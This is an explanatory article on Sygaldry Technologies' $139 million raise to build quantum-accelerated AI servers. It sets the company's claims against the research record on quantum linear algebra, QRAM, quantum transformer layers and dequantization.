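# Sygaldry's $139 million plan for quantum-accelerated AI servers

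## What Sygaldry announced and the technology behind it

Sygaldry Technologies, a start-up in Ann Arbor, Michigan, plans to sell what it calls quantum-accelerated AI servers. These are data-centre machines in which a quantum processor works beside ordinary chips on AI tasks. A quantum computer holds information in physical systems, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits, whose quantum behaviour engineers can control. For certain mathematical problems, it needs far fewer steps than the best known method on an ordinary, or classical, computer. The company's prospects depend on whether the heavy computations inside today's AI models are among those problems, which is disputed.

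On 14 April 2026, Sygaldry announced that it had raised $139 million to build quantum-accelerated AI servers. *Sygaldry Raises $139 Million to Build Quantum Computers For AI* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) contains the company's full press release.

### The money and the founders

Sygaldry raised the $139 million in two rounds. Initialized Capital, a venture firm that specialises in young companies, led the $34 million seed round. A seed round is usually a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, who judge it mostly on its founders and idea. Breakthrough Energy Ventures, the climate-technology fund that Bill Gates founded, led the $105 million Series A in March 2026. A Series A is the next and normally larger sale, and it pays for turning the idea into a product.

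The release gives no date for the seed round. Garfinkle (2026), in *Chad Rigetti’s Sygaldry raises $139 million to bring quantum hardware to AI*, a Fortune exclusive, wrote in April 2026 that it closed "back in August", which must mean August 2025. *Sygaldry IPO*, a profile by Forge, a broker of shares in private companies, gives the same month. The $139 million total matches the notice of a private share sale that Sygaldry filed with the US securities regulator on the day of the announcement. *Sygaldry Technologies, Inc*, Innolope's summary of that notice, gives the exact figure as $139,034,650 and lists the board as the three founders plus Christian Garcia and Andrew Sather.

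In the release, Sygaldry names twelve further investors: 468 Capital, Expeditions Fund, IQT, Morpheus Ventures, Overmatch Ventures, QDNL Participations, Rock Yard Ventures, RRE Ventures, Switch Ventures, the University of Michigan, WTI and Y Combinator. IQT, also known as In-Q-Tel, looks for technology useful to US intelligence agencies. Forge lists nineteen more backers. QDNL Participations' *We’re backing Chad Rigetti’s quantum-accelerated AI servers* describes Sygaldry's chief executive as one of the fund's own partners, so the fund's enthusiasm is not independent.

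That chief executive is Chad Rigetti, who founded the quantum-computer maker Rigetti Computing in 2013 and took it public on Nasdaq in 2022 through a merger with a listed shell company. Company filings show that he left later that year, not in 2023 as The Next Web states in *Quantum computing pioneer Chad Rigetti is back*. He gave notice on 7 November that he meant to resign as president, chief executive and director, according to Rigetti Computing's *Form 8-K* (2022) of 9 November. Within a week the company had an interim chief executive and Rigetti held only a non-executive role, The Quantum Insider reported in *Rigetti Computing Delays Third Quarter Results, Appoints Interim CEO* (2022). His resignation from the board took effect on 15 December, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2022) of 16 December.

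Sygaldry followed in 2024. Rigetti took the name from a fantasy novel by Patrick Rothfuss, in which sygaldry is the craft of inscribing runes on objects to control heat or light. The earliest official record is the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2024), a form filed that October for a Delaware corporation with a Santa Monica address and Rigetti as its only officer. Oddly, the form lists the type of business as an online library of reusable software components. That may be a clerical error or reflect an earlier plan, but the company hasn't explained it in its later statements.

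Idalia Friedson, the second founder, helped set up a quantum policy centre at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. She later worked at Rigetti Computing, where she helped take the company public, and was chief strategy officer at Strangeworks, a quantum software company. She and Chad Rigetti publicly launched Sygaldry in spring 2025, when it joined Y Combinator, which gives start-ups a little money and several months of coaching. The Quantum Insider's *New Startup Sygaldry Aims to Rethink AI Infrastructure With Quantum Hardware* (2025), which covered the launch, mentioned only the two of them. The third founder, Michael Keiser, is an AI scientist.

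Ann Arbor SPARK's *Sygaldry raises $139M to build quantum computers for AI* (2026) reports that the company moved to Ann Arbor later in 2025 and that the local development agency helped it recruit and find a site. Its quantum laboratory is at Domino's Farms, an office complex north of the city, and it has a second office in San Francisco. In an interview for Purpose Jobs' *A Quantum Company Building Servers for AI Chose Ann Arbor*, Friedson called Sygaldry "arguably the only company" wholly devoted to improving AI with quantum computing.

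### What the company promises

In its April release, Sygaldry says its servers "aim to exponentially speed up critical AI algorithms". On its home page, *Quantum-Accelerated AI*, the company makes a stronger claim, that it is building servers "to exponentially speed up training and inference" at a fraction of the cost and energy of classical machines alone. Speeding up one algorithm exponentially may speed up a whole training job far less. If an algorithm took up half of a job's running time and a quantum processor made it instantaneous, the job would finish twice as fast. For the stronger claim to hold, the quantum processor would have to speed up the work that takes up nearly all of the running time.

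At its 2025 launch, the company said users would notice shorter development cycles, quicker fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular purpose), and faster chatbot text and image generation. Keiser now describes two lines of work. In one, the hardware speeds up algorithms that AI teams already use, through software that plugs into their existing tools. In the other, Sygaldry designs "quantum-native" approaches to AI that classical machines could not match.

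Sygaldry says its machine will combine several types of qubit, the quantum counterpart of the bit, in one fault-tolerant architecture. On its home page, the company compares this to a classical computer, which uses different technologies for memory, storage and processor logic. The machine would work alongside GPUs, the highly parallel chips on which most AI models run, rather than replace them. Friedson describes it as a co-processor, and Rigetti as "an accelerator for the GPU pod", a pod being a cluster of GPUs with very fast links between them. Sygaldry has advertised for a *Systems Architect* to design a server that connects directly to those links. A quantum processor in that position would have to exchange data with the GPUs during a computation, so any delay at the connection would reduce the time it saved.

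Rigetti told Garfinkle that he wants machines in commercial production, speeding up AI workloads, "around the end of the decade". Before then, according to QDNL Participations, Sygaldry plans to use the new money to enlarge its team and deliver a "first full-stack server prototype", a complete system from the qubits up to the software.

Like Sygaldry, the physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, expect advanced AI systems to draw on quantum computation. The benefits they put first in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026) are precise sensing, simulation of nature and the solution of hard mathematical problems. Sygaldry is betting instead on cheaper training and cheaper chatbots, a more immediately commercial goal.

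The release, the home page and the press coverage of the funding do not give the number of qubits, error rate, operating speed or power consumption. They also include no prototype results, customers or prices. The release does not specify which algorithms count as critical.

Sygaldry also does not name its qubit types there. In another job advertisement, for an *Experimental Quantum Physicist*, the company seeks experience with atomic and optical, solid-state or superconducting systems, which rules out few designs. A third advertisement, for a *Quantum Error Correction Theorist*, is more informative because the person hired would develop the error-correction schemes that join the different qubit types into one machine. A central piece of the design was therefore still a research task when the company placed the advertisement. This is normal for a company at such an early stage, but it means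 that the "fault-tolerant architecture" is something Sygaldry intends to build.

The release also omits the valuation. Forge estimates from the company's certificates of incorporation that Sygaldry was worth $225 million after the seed round and $408.33 million after the Series A. On those figures, the Series A investors hold about a quarter of the company.

### Training and inference

An AI model of the current kind is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Large language models, which produce text, can have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training is the search for good values. The computer runs the model on examples and scores its errors with a formula, the loss L. It then works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. If θ stands for the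 parameters and η for the size of the shift, one step is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

where ∇L, the gradient, lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times over an enormous body of data.

Inference is the use of the finished model. A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A diffusion model, the common type of image generator, starts with random noise and removes it in a series of passes to leave a picture. Most of the computation in both kinds of model is multiplying large tables of numbers, which GPUs do extremely well, and both end by drawing a sample from a probability distribution. This sampling is relevant because quantum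 computers also inherently produce random samples.

### How a quantum computer works

A classical bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a qubit is a combination of both,

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

where |0⟩ and |1⟩ are two distinguishable conditions of the hardware, for example two energy levels of an atom. The numbers α and β are amplitudes. They may be negative or complex, and their squared sizes add up to 1. Physicists call such a combination a superposition. Nobody can observe the amplitudes directly. Measurement of the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and it leaves the qubit in whichever state matches the result, so that the original amplitudes are lost.

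A gate is a controlled operation on one or more qubits, often a laser or microwave pulse, that changes the amplitudes. The Hadamard gate turns |0⟩ into an equal mixture (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and turns |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. After one Hadamard gate, a qubit that started in state |0⟩ is equally likely to be measured as 0 or 1. If a second Hadamard gate is applied before measuring, the result is always 0. The second gate turns the |0⟩ part of the mixture into ½|0⟩ + ½|1⟩ and the |1⟩ part into ½|0⟩ − ½|1⟩, so the two contributions to |1⟩ cancel and the two contributions to |0⟩ add up to 1.

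This effect is called interference. It has no counterpart in ordinary probability, where chances are never negative and so cannot cancel. For example, a coin tossed twice is just as random as a coin tossed once. Designing a quantum algorithm largely means arranging gates so that the routes to wrong answers cancel and the routes to right ones add up, but for many problems nobody knows how to do this.

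The number of amplitudes doubles with each added qubit. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. Fifty qubits have more than a quadrillion. Gates that act on two qubits can entangle them, which means that describing each qubit separately does not fully describe the pair.

Measuring n qubits, the final step called readout, yields only n ordinary bits, a single random draw from the 2ⁿ possibilities. A quantum computer therefore cannot try all 2ⁿ answers at once and report the best. Learning the amplitudes themselves requires running the whole computation many times and collecting statistics. State preparation, which means putting the qubits into a state that represents the data, can take about as many steps as there are numbers to load. Training sets contain a great many numbers, and if loading them takes that long, even a very fast computation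 afterwards saves little time.

### Errors and fault tolerance

Stray fields, heat and imperfect pulses easily disturb a qubit's amplitudes, and even a good two-qubit gate fails about once in a thousand operations. At that rate, a computation with 10,000 such gates would run without a fault about once in 22,000 attempts. Many of the algorithms people hope to run need millions or billions of gates.

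The remedy is redundancy. In a simple classical version, a computer stores three copies of a bit and takes a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability p, the vote is wrong only when at least two copies flip, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is 1 in 100, the vote is wrong about 1 time in 3,400.

Quantum mechanics rules out the direct equivalent, because no operation can copy an unknown quantum state and reading the qubits directly would destroy the superposition. Quantum error correction instead spreads the state of one logical qubit over many physical qubits, which are the individual devices or atoms. Extra measurements show whether neighbouring qubits disagree without revealing the value the group encodes. A classical program called the decoder uses the pattern of disagreements to infer which errors probably occurred. It has to detect changes in the sign of an amplitude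 as well as flips between 0 and 1, because a wrong sign ruins the interference.

A larger code makes the logical qubit steadily more reliable only if the physical qubits err less often than a threshold rate. Otherwise, each added qubit introduces more errors than the code removes. For the surface code, the most thoroughly studied scheme, the threshold is around 1 in 100. In its standard layout, the surface code needs 49 physical qubits per logical qubit to correct any two errors, and 1,249 to correct any twelve. Newer codes need fewer, but they usually require more complicated wiring or movement of qubits. With any of these codes, a machine's headline count of physical qubits can be far higher than the number available for an algorithm.

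A fault-tolerant quantum computer can run long computations reliably because it corrects errors as they occur, including errors in the gates and in the measurements used to check for errors. Correction must be fast as well as accurate, because errors accumulate while the decoder works. Rigetti Computing, Chad Rigetti's former company, told investors in *Rigetti Announces $15M Investment in Riverlane to Accelerate Quantum Error Correction R&D* (2026), dated 30 November, that reliable results will depend on detecting and correcting errors "in real time". It was announcing its purchase of a stake in Riverlane, a British error-correction firm. Sygaldry aims to do this with several types of qubit in one machine.

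### Quadratic and exponential speedup

In computer science, "exponentially faster" means that as the problem gets bigger, the number of classical steps grows exponentially relative to the number of quantum steps. With a quadratic speedup, which is far more modest, the quantum method needs about the square root of the number of classical steps.

The standard example of a quadratic speedup is Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm, which finds one marked item among N possibilities in roughly √N steps. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring whole numbers comes close to an exponential speedup over the best known classical method. A quantum advantage measured this way can shrink if someone finds a better classical method.

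The table below compares the two for a hypothetical problem of size n that takes a classical computer 2ⁿ steps. The exponential speedup assumes a quantum method that takes n³ steps.

| Problem size n | Classical steps (2ⁿ) | With a quadratic speedup (2ⁿᐟ²) | With an exponential speedup (n³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1,024 | 8,000 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1 million | 64,000 |
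| 60 | about 1.2 quintillion | about 1.1 billion | 216,000 |

At n = 10 the exponential speedup gives almost no benefit, and up to n = 20 the method with the quadratic speedup needs fewer steps. On larger problems, the exponential method needs fewer, by a growing margin. So a claim of exponential speedup is incomplete until someone says at what problem size it becomes useful, and whether real AI workloads are that large by the same measure.

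Running time also depends on how long each step takes. A fault-tolerant quantum step involves many physical operations and rounds of checking, while a GPU carries out a vast number of simple operations in parallel. If, purely for illustration, one quantum step took as long as a million classical ones, the quadratic speedup would almost disappear at n = 40, because its million steps would take about as long as the trillion classical steps they replace. The exponential method would still finish about 17 times sooner than the classical computer. At n = 20, though, it would be much slower, because its 8,000 steps would take as long as 8 billion classical steps, while the classical computer needs only a million.

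## Finding an AI computation that a quantum computer could speed up

The obvious candidates for Sygaldry's "critical AI algorithms" are the operations that take up most of the running time of today's models. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. On paper, a quantum algorithm exists for every main operation in a transformer. Whether any of them saves time depends largely on how data gets into the quantum computer and how the results get out.

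### What a transformer spends its time on

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096. A text of N tokens becomes a table with N rows and d columns, which the model passes through a stack of similar layers (32 in Llama 2 7B).

Each layer first multiplies the table by three matrices of trained weights, which gives three new tables, the queries Q, keys K and values V. It then calculates

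attention = softmax(QKᵀ/c) V

where c is a constant. Each entry of QKᵀ is a score for how relevant one token is to another. The softmax function turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1: it takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average over the text. A feed-forward network then multiplies each token's vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as GELU (a smooth curve, near zero for very negative inputs and near the input itself for large positive ones) and multiplies by a second weight matrix. After both stages, the layer adds the stage's input back to its output, which engineers call a skip connection, and rescales the result.

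Chatbot software normally keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory. In the standard layout, each new token then takes about 12d² multiplications per layer for the weight matrices and about 2Nd for attention. With d = 4,096, the weight matrices need about 200 million multiplications, and attention needs more than that only when the text is longer than about 25,000 tokens. The nonlinear functions and the rescaling take a few operations per number. Training does the same work forwards, then goes backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which takes about twice as many multiplications as the forward pass. Updating the parameters afterwards takes little computation by comparison.

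A quantum processor that sped up only softmax or GELU would therefore save very little. A useful one has to speed up multiplication by large matrices, or replace the whole sequence of training steps with something faster.

### Getting 4,096 numbers in and out

Quantum linear algebra starts with amplitude encoding, which stores a vector in the amplitudes of a quantum state. Twelve qubits have 2¹² = 4,096 amplitudes, so one Llama 2 token vector fits in 12 logical qubits as

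|x⟩ = (x₀|0⟩ + x₁|1⟩ + … + x₄₀₉₅|4095⟩) / ‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by it makes the squared amplitudes add up to 1. A billion numbers fit in 30 qubits. This compression is the source of the hoped-for exponential speedups.

Loading is much less compact. For 4,096 arbitrary numbers, the circuit needs roughly 4,096 adjustable rotations.

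Reading the 4,096 numbers back out takes even more work than loading them. Measuring the 12 qubits gives a single whole number from 0 to 4,095, and the probability of getting j is xⱼ²/‖x‖², the square of the amplitude xⱼ/‖x‖. A typical amplitude is 1/64, because the squares of all 4,096 amplitudes add up to 1. The number of runs needed to estimate the amplitudes to within an error δ grows as 1/δ², so estimating them all to within a tenth of that typical size takes on the order of 400,000 runs. Each run has to load the vector again, so together the runs need about 1.7 billion rotations.

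A classical computer can multiply the same vector by a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million multiplications, about a hundredth as many. So even if the quantum computer did the multiplication instantly, it would still be slower. Longer vectors do not help, because both counts grow as the square of the vector's length.

To provide a speedup, a quantum method has to avoid at least one of these bottlenecks. It might start from data that a short formula generates, do a lot of computation between loading and measurement, or need only a little information at the end. Choosing the next token is promising on this last point because it takes only one sample from a distribution.

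### Multiplying by a matrix

Gates can rotate the vector of amplitudes but cannot stretch or shrink it. Mathematicians call such operations unitary. Weight matrices are usually not unitary, so quantum programmers use a block encoding, which places a scaled-down copy of the matrix A in one corner of a larger unitary matrix U:

U = [ A/α  * ; *  * ]

The asterisks stand for whatever entries make U unitary. The scaling factor α must be at least as large as the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. To multiply a vector x by A, the computer adds extra qubits in state 0, applies U and measures the extra qubits. If they all read 0, the remaining qubits hold the vector Ax, rescaled to length 1. Otherwise the run has failed.

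In the smallest example, A is the single number 0.6, α is 1 and U has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Measuring the extra qubit then gives 0 with probability 0.6² = 0.36. In general, the probability of success is (‖Ax‖/(α‖x‖))², so a large α leads to many failures. Amplitude amplification, which is related to Grover's search, reduces the expected number of attempts to roughly its square root.

The amount of computation a multiplication needs therefore depends heavily on α. For an arbitrary matrix stored in a quantum-readable memory, the standard construction makes α equal to the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix that only rotates vectors, without stretching them, still has a Frobenius norm of 64. A sparse matrix, one with few nonzero entries in each row and column, can have a smaller α.

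Programmers can add and multiply block encodings and apply a polynomial to the encoded matrix. A polynomial of degree k takes about k uses of the circuit. Programmers can include nonlinear functions in the calculation this way because polynomials can approximate exponentials and other smooth curves.

### Solving linear equations

The best-known algorithm in this field, the work of Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd in 2008, solves linear equations. Given an n × n matrix A and a vector b, the Harrow-Hassidim-Lloyd algorithm (HHL) finds the x for which Ax = b. It relies on the eigenvectors of A, the special directions in which A only multiplies a vector by a number, the eigenvalue λ. It runs as follows:

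1. Prepare the state |b⟩, which is automatically a combination of eigenvectors.
2. Apply the operation e^(−iAt) for various times t. Each eigenvector picks up a phase that depends on its λ, and a routine called phase estimation writes λ into extra qubits.
3. Rotate one further qubit so that its amplitude for "success" is proportional to 1/λ.
4. Undo the phase estimation, then measure the further qubit and keep the runs that succeed.

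If b is 0.6 times an eigenvector of A with λ = 1 plus 0.8 times one with λ = ½, the surviving state is proportional to 0.6 times the first eigenvector plus 1.6 times the second. That sum is the solution x, because A multiplies each eigenvector by its λ, and dividing by λ reverses this.

The running time grows roughly as log(n)·κs/ε, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explained in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature Physics* as *Read the fine print* (2015). Here s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A, and ε is the error allowed. The condition number κ is the ratio of A's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, ignoring signs. It is large when A shrinks vectors in some direction much more than in others, which makes the equations hard to solve.

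For a million equations with s = 10, κ = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 2 million steps. Conjugate gradients, a standard classical method for suitable matrices, needs about 260 million multiplications. If κ is a million instead, the figures rise to about 20 billion and 26 billion, and the advantage almost disappears. The classical method also returns all million entries of x, while HHL leaves them encoded in the amplitudes of a quantum state.

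Aaronson's "fine print" consists of four conditions. The computer must prepare |b⟩ and apply e^(−iAt) quickly, κ must stay small, and the user must need only limited statistics about x. The exponential speedup disappears if κ or the time for either operation grows as a power of n, or if the user wants the individual entries of x.

When Aaronson wrote, he knew of only one attempt to work through a whole application, by B. David Clader, Bryan Jacobs and Chad Sprouse. Their application was calculating how objects scatter electromagnetic waves. The numbers could be calculated from the objects' geometry with a formula, so there was no large dataset to load, but they could not rule out a fast classical method for the same restricted problem. Harrow and his co-authors had also proved that linear equations can encode any quantum algorithm, including Shor's. If quantum computers have an exponential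 advantage on anything, HHL must therefore have one on some equations. Aaronson objected that those equations are highly artificial.

### Quantum random access memory

Most of these proposals rely on quantum random access memory, or QRAM, to load data. An ordinary memory takes one address and returns the number stored there, whereas a QRAM would take a superposition of addresses and return the matching superposition of contents. If the QRAM stored the 4,096 numbers in a suitable tree of partial sums, preparing the 12-qubit state would take on the order of 12² = 144 steps. Writing the numbers into the memory would still take thousands of steps, but a model's weights stay fixed after training, so an operator would write them once and use them for many queries.

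A superposed query has to reach every cell of the memory. Samuel Jaques and Arthur Rattew based their critique in *QRAM* (2023) on the resources this takes. They call a QRAM "active" if the energy for each query grows in proportion to the size of the memory. The same resources could then run many classical processors in parallel, and many quantum linear algebra methods lose their advantage. Aaronson similarly pointed out that a classical machine with a separate processor for every stored number could solve the linear equations in about (log n)² steps. Any QRAM built from error-corrected qubits is active, because every qubit needs constant classical processing.

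A "passive" QRAM would use much less energy per query, but it cannot have conventional error correction throughout. Its answers would be noisy, and it would still have to be connected to an error-corrected processor. One idea is to distil several noisy queries into a cleaner resource state, then apply the query to the processor's protected qubits by teleportation, a procedure based on entanglement and measurement. *QRAM* proves that schemes of this type need about as many resources as an error-corrected memory would.

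*A distillation-teleportation protocol for fault-tolerant QRAM* (Dalzell, Gilyén and colleagues, 2025) presents a way round that result. A classical computer rewrites the memory after each teleportation attempt, according to the measured outcome. *From Bits to Qubits* (2026), a September review of data encoding, rates this as currently the most promising route. The quantum work grows only with powers of the logarithm of the memory size, but the classical work grows in proportion to the size itself. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix would need on the order of 16.8 million classical operations per query, as many as it takes to multiply a vector by the matrix classically. Simple hardware might do the rewriting quickly in parallel, but the energy used would still have to be counted. How best to connect a noisy QRAM to a fault-tolerant computer remains an open problem.

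Rattew is more hopeful about QRAM than his critique might suggest. *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (Rattew, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares QRAM with the DRAM chips in ordinary computers. DRAM is technically active because it draws power for every bit it stores, but programmers ignore this because the processor usually draws more. An error-corrected quantum processor will probably draw so much power that a moderately sized QRAM, perhaps of terabytes, could be "practically passive" by comparison. Nobody yet knows how much power QRAM would draw relative to the processor, and a low ratio would not by itself make the combined machine cheaper than a GPU, because the processor would still use so much power.

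### A transformer layer on a quantum computer

*Quantum linear algebra is all you need for Transformer architectures* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines these tools into a complete transformer layer. It assumes that the model is already trained and that block encodings of the text table and the weight matrices are available.

Attention was the most intricate part. Block encodings of Q and K combine into one of QKᵀ, and a polynomial approximates the exponential. If amplitudes are proportional to the exponentials of half the scores, their squares are proportional to the exponentials of the full scores. Softmax's division then happens automatically, because squared amplitudes always add up to 1, so these squares are exactly the softmax weights. GELU also works well, because a polynomial of modest degree approximates it closely. ReLU, an older function with a sharp corner at zero, has no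 efficient polynomial approximation.

Guo and colleagues proved that their circuit can prepare a state whose d amplitudes are the layer's output for one chosen token. The number of times it uses the input circuits grows with d, powers of log N and the scaling factors α. If the scaling factors stayed constant as the text grew longer, the speedup would be exponential in N.

Guo and colleagues measured several open models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, and found that the Frobenius norm of the text table typically grows as about √N rather than staying constant. That norm sets α when the data come from QRAM. In the regime they consider realistic, the quantum layer uses its inputs about d^1.5·√N times, compared with roughly Nd + d² classical operations. The table gives both counts for d = 4,096, leaving out constants and logarithms.

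| Tokens N | Classical operations | Uses of the quantum inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 21 million | 8.4 million | 2.5 |
| 4,096 | 34 million | 17 million | 2 |
| 65,536 | 285 million | 67 million | 4 |
| 1,048,576 | 4.3 billion | 268 million | 16 |

For long texts this is a quadratic speedup in N, but even at a million tokens the ratio is only 16. Each use of the inputs also requires a QRAM query and many error-corrected gates, whereas a classical operation is one multiplication. Guo and colleagues measured weight matrices in larger models, and the results suggest the true count could be somewhat lower than they assumed. They think larger speedups may exist in other regimes, but they do not claim to have proved an overall advantage.

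Extending the method to a full model is harder, since the next layer needs the output vectors of all the tokens. Guo and colleagues suggest measuring each vector repeatedly and writing the results back into QRAM, which brings back the 1/δ² scaling of readout. Feeding one quantum layer directly into the next often makes the amount of computation grow exponentially with the number of layers.

### Several layers without a break

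Rattew and colleagues showed how to run several nonlinear layers without reading anything out between them. They used a residual network, or ResNet, an image-recognition design with skip connections. The circuit draws one label from a distribution close to the network's true output, so each run ends in a useful result. They note that choosing the next token in a language model is the same kind of task.

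Nonlinearity is the obstacle because quantum gates are linear. A circuit can square the entries of a vector x only if the circuit itself depends on x. For example, multiplying x by a matrix with x₁, x₂, … along its diagonal gives x₁², x₂², …, but building that matrix requires additional uses of the circuit that prepares x. Each nonlinear layer therefore contains several copies of all the layers before it, and the number of copies multiplies with each nonlinear layer. Skip connections solve a separate problem by keeping the encoded vector from shrinking towards zero, which would make almost every run fail.

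With both the input and the weights in QRAM, the number of steps for k blocks of layers and an input of N numbers grows roughly as

(log₂(√N/ε))^(2k+1) × (log₂ N)²

For a fixed k, this is an exponential speedup in N over a classical computer, which needs about N² multiplications for the network's final, dense layer. But the number of quantum steps rises steeply with k. For an input of about a million numbers, an error of 1 in 100 and all constants set to 1, three blocks need about 140 billion steps and four need about 39 trillion. The final layer takes 1.1 trillion multiplications classically, so the quantum advantage is gone by the fourth block. With 32 blocks, the number of layers in Llama 2 7B, the formula gives more than 10⁸⁰ steps.

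Rattew and colleagues suspect that no quantum algorithm can avoid this growth in general. They propose either using quantum computers for wide, shallow networks or stopping periodically to read out the vector and start again.

The paper also proves smaller speedups that rely less on QRAM. If only the weights are in QRAM, loading the input takes about N steps, and the speedup is quartic, with quantum running time growing as N and classical running time as N⁴. To achieve this, the design multiplies every number from one branch of the network by every number from another, which expands N values to N², and then applies a dense matrix to the result. For an input of only 4,096 numbers, that matrix would have 281 trillion entries, far more than the number of weights in a typical large language model. With no QRAM and no final matrix, the speedup is quadratic.

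All three results compare the quantum circuit with an exact classical calculation. The quantum circuit is allowed a small error and gives only a sample, so a classical method that also had to give only an approximate sample might come closer to its speed.

The assumption that the input is already in QRAM is more reasonable when little of the input changes at a time. Rattew and colleagues point out that each exchange in a chat adds only a few tokens to a long text, so the software could make a small update to the memory rather than reload it. The same would apply to video in which few pixels change between frames.

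### Training by solving equations

Training is also difficult to speed up because its result is the full set of parameters, a kind of output that a quantum computer is slow to deliver. *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes limiting this problem by training only sparse networks.

In their scheme, a classical computer first trains an ordinary network and then prunes it, keeping, say, the largest 10 per cent of the weights. The quantum computer then carries out the next stretch of gradient descent. Each step depends nonlinearly on the current parameters, so HHL cannot handle it directly. A technique called Carleman linearization treats the parameters, the products of every two parameters, of every three and so on as separate unknowns, linked by linear equations. A network with 7 million parameters has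 about 49 trillion pairs, but 46 qubits have enough amplitudes to represent them all. HHL then solves for every training step at once, and repeated measurements recover the final parameters.

Liu and colleagues proved that for n parameters and T training steps, this takes time proportional to T or T², multiplied by a power of log n and a power of 1/ε. The proof requires small training steps, a sparse model and "dissipative" training, which roughly means that the loss curves upwards in most directions, as in a bowl, so that small errors shrink. Errors grow exponentially where the loss curves downwards.

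They tested these conditions by simulating the training of image classifiers on classical computers. In a network with 7 million parameters, training was dissipative at first, but the bound on the error soon began to grow exponentially. They countered this by reading out the parameters every 100 steps and reloading them, which reduced the network's accuracy. Ten steps of ordinary training after each readout restored the accuracy, but reloading the resulting dense parameters would require QRAM. For a larger network, with 103 million parameters, they checked only the curvature.

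Readout remains a problem even after pruning. Ten per cent of 7 million values is still 700,000, and if the fraction stays at 10 per cent, the number to read grows in proportion to the model. To keep the exponential speedup in n, the network would have to become sparser as it grew. Liu and colleagues also claim a speedup only over particular classical training algorithms, not over every classical way of getting an equally good model.

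### When classical methods catch up

Even if a quantum algorithm meets all of Aaronson's conditions, there may be a comparably fast classical algorithm that nobody has found yet. One was later found for one of the field's most convincing examples, a quantum algorithm for recommending products to customers that Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published in 2016. Its running time grew only with powers of the logarithm of the numbers of customers and products, while the best classical methods then known took exponentially longer. In *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (2018), the physicist John Preskill welcomed it as a significant speedup for a real application, but warned that nobody had a convincing argument that classical computers could not do the same.

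Within months Ewin Tang, who had been trying to prove that no classical algorithm could come close to the speed of the quantum one, found one that was only polynomially slower. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018) describes it. To prepare quantum states quickly, Kerenidis and Prakash had stored the data in a tree whose branches record sums of squared entries. Tang saw that a classical program can walk down the same tree, choosing each branch with probability proportional to its sum. With 4,096 entries, it reaches a single one after 12 choices. It picks each entry with the same probability that measuring the quantum state would give. If the matrix of preferences has low rank, meaning that combinations of a few basic patterns of taste explain most of it, a modest number of these samples is enough to make good recommendations.

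Researchers call this dequantization. Tang later dequantized a quantum method for principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a dataset, and *Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithms for Singular Value Transformation* (2019) applied the approach to a broader family of matrix calculations. Aaronson had already shown a small case of this with a quantum algorithm that sorts vectors into clusters by comparing them. If the vectors' entries are similar enough in size to load easily, classical random sampling is at most quadratically slower than the quantum algorithm.

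Arrazola, Delgado, Lloyd and colleagues offer a reasonable defence of quantum methods in *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (2019). They ran the new classical methods on tasks such as film recommendation and portfolio selection. The methods did better than their theoretical guarantees suggested, but performed well only on very large matrices with low rank and a low condition number. The researchers argued that practical datasets are often sparse and high-rank, and that quantum algorithms can handle such data.

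Rattew and colleagues make a similar case for their multilayer network. They expect that someone could dequantize its convolutional blocks, which look for local patterns in an image. But its final layer can be any dense, full-rank matrix, and the known dequantization methods need low rank or sparsity. This is a good reason to think that existing techniques won't remove the speedup, but it doesn't prove that no classical method exists. The quantum recommendation algorithm also had no known dequantization until Tang found one.

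A general dequantization of HHL is very unlikely, because it would give a fast classical simulation of every quantum algorithm. It is still unknown whether the matrices in useful AI models are among the cases where the quantum advantage remains, and none of the inference or training results above resolves this for a large language model.

### Small trainable circuits

Many papers on "quantum AI" describe much more modest designs, based on small trainable circuits that can run on present hardware. *A Survey of Quantum Transformers* (2025) distinguishes these from designs based on quantum linear algebra, which need a fault-tolerant machine. A trainable circuit has gates with adjustable angles. Classical software feeds in a few numbers, measures the output and adjusts the angles, much as it would adjust the weights of a neural network.

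Researchers have put such circuits into several kinds of model. Cherrat, Kerenidis and colleagues, in *Quantum Vision Transformers*, used them as attention layers. In simulation, the resulting models matched and sometimes beat classical ones on small sets of medical images, and the team also ran experiments using up to six qubits on real hardware. Pecilli and Rosati (2026), in *Quantum Attention by Overlap Interference*, trained a simulated circuit to predict classical sequences and the behaviour of a quantum system. *Quantum Adaptive Excitation Network with Variational Quantum Circuits for Channel Attention* (2025) reports that an image classifier became more accurate when a circuit replaced one of its small classical blocks.

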